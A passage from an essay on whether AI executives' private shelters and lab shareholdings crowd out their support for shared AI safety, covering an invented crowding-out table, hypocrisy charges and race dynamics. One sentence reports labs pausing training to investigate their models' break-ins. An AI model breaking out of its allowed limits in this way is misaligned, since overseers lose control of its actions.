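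Some former allies now consider Anthropic a danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters and called for a ban on AI that builds better AI. Anthropic replied that it wants companies to compete on safety in "a race to the top".

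Many of the founders' employees also speak out despite owning shares. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, says that the most senior employees are the most concerned (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Those employees presumably also own more stock than most of their colleagues. More than 1,300 employees of leading labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a July 2026 letter that called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

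### Why the table can't settle the cause

Worry about AI can lead someone both to buy a hedge and to work on safety. So hedge owners could do more for shared safety than other people, even if each hedge made its owner do less than they otherwise would. In this invented example, owning a shelter reduces a person's giving by a sixth, whether or not they are worried, but worried people are much more likely to own one.

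| | Worried insiders | Calm insiders | All insiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shelter owners | 120 | 160 | 280 |
| Their average gift to safety work | $100,000 | $10,000 | About $48,600 |
| People without a shelter | 80 | 640 | 720 |
| Their average gift to safety work | $120,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |

Finding out how shelters affect giving would require comparing people who are equally worried. Comparing only the totals would show shelter owners giving twice as much, which might wrongly suggest that shelters encourage generosity. Nobody has measured how worried the six insiders or groups in the table are.

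Business interests can also lead a company to oppose safety laws even if its leaders have no private hedge. Meta would have reason to resist expensive rules even if Zuckerberg had never built anything on Kauai. Business interests can lead a company to support safety laws too. David Sacks, then an AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear to obtain rules that would suit it. A company with a large safety team can comply with a testing law more easily than a start-up can, though Anthropic was worried about AI long before it had a market position to protect.

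People may also seek private protection because they have given up on shared protection. Someone who campaigns for a safety law for years and fails may then buy a remote house. An outsider might wrongly conclude that they stopped campaigning because they had a refuge.

A better test would follow the same people over time. For example, a researcher could survey lab employees before and after they can sell their shares, and see whether those who sell the most become more supportive of a pause. Even that would be imperfect, because people who already favour a pause may be more eager to sell.

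### The charge of hypocrisy

An opinion piece in Silicon Canals, one of the fullest versions of the charge, contrasts Altman's speeches about benefiting humanity with his old plan to fly to Thiel's house in New Zealand. The writer argues that people with an escape route can take bigger risks with everyone else's lives because their own losses are limited, and calls this problem "exit distortion". The piece compares these people to generals who never visit the front and executives with generous severance packages.

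Howard Yu, a business professor, made an earlier version of the complaint in IMD's *What tech's survivalist billionaires should be doing instead*. He compares bunker owners to the Norse in Greenland, whose last well-supplied settlement failed when starving neighbours crowded in. He concludes that rich people should use their technology on shared problems instead of hiding. His argument is mainly that bunkers won't work. If he is right and owners realise it, their bunkers give them no reason to neglect shared safety, because they still depend on everyone else.

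Altman replies that his buildings wouldn't help if AGI went wrong, so they can't be an escape from the technology he is building. Zuckerberg denies that his shelter is a doomsday bunker. A more general defence is that people can prepare for a disaster while trying to prevent it, just as a careful driver still wears a seat belt. Silicon Canals accepts that doing both may be rational but objects that the people who decide how much risk is acceptable are the least exposed to it.

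Lab leaders face a different accusation, that they warn about AI while building it. They usually answer that less careful rivals would build it anyway. Nolan reports that former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon sees this reasoning as part of the problem, because it keeps Anthropic "locked in a race to get there first".

Some of the charge doesn't fit the facts. Silicon Canals claims, without giving a count, that AI safety workers and bunker owners at the top of the technology industry are almost the same people. It also predicts that executives who meant what they said would promote measures such as a basic income. Altman put about $14 million of his own money into a trial that gave 1,000 Americans $1,000 a month for three years. He was funding research into a shared protection against job loss while he owned land and emergency supplies.

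The piece is more persuasive when it argues that extinction receives much more attention and money than job losses because extinction threatens the rich too. Crowding out would produce that pattern, since the rich can hedge against job losses and disruption but not against extinction. But donors may also favour work on extinction because they think extinction would be far worse than mass unemployment.

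Owning a shelter is not hypocritical in itself, and no executive is known to have built a refuge from AI while telling the public there was nothing to fear. But complaints about fairness don't depend on hypocrisy, because a lab leader can be honest about the danger and still impose it on people who never agreed to it and can't afford a refuge.

### Shelters and lab stakes judged separately

There is little reason to think that shelters have made AI insiders do less about extinction or takeover. No insider is known to have cut back on safety work after acquiring one, and the experiments show strong crowding out only when private protection can fully replace shared protection. Crowding out is more plausible for public resilience measures such as backup power and stocks of medicine. Nobody seems to have checked whether executives with self-sufficient homes support these measures less than their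 peers do.

If shelters matter so little, Silicon Canals' proposal that the people at the top "burn their escape plans" would also achieve little.

Stakes in AI labs are more worrying, because large owners tend to support measures that require little of their companies, such as publishing safety plans, or that would bind their rivals too. They have been much less willing to stop development on their own. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins, but that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said soon afterwards that he favoured voluntary slowdowns as well as binding rules for every lab. This is what you would expect from people who fear both AI and losing the race to build it.

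Personal wealth may be only a small part of the explanation. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, yet he has pushed its development as hard as rivals with billions of dollars in shares have pushed theirs. An executive who gave away every share would still have investors, employees with stock, and competitors who might not stop.
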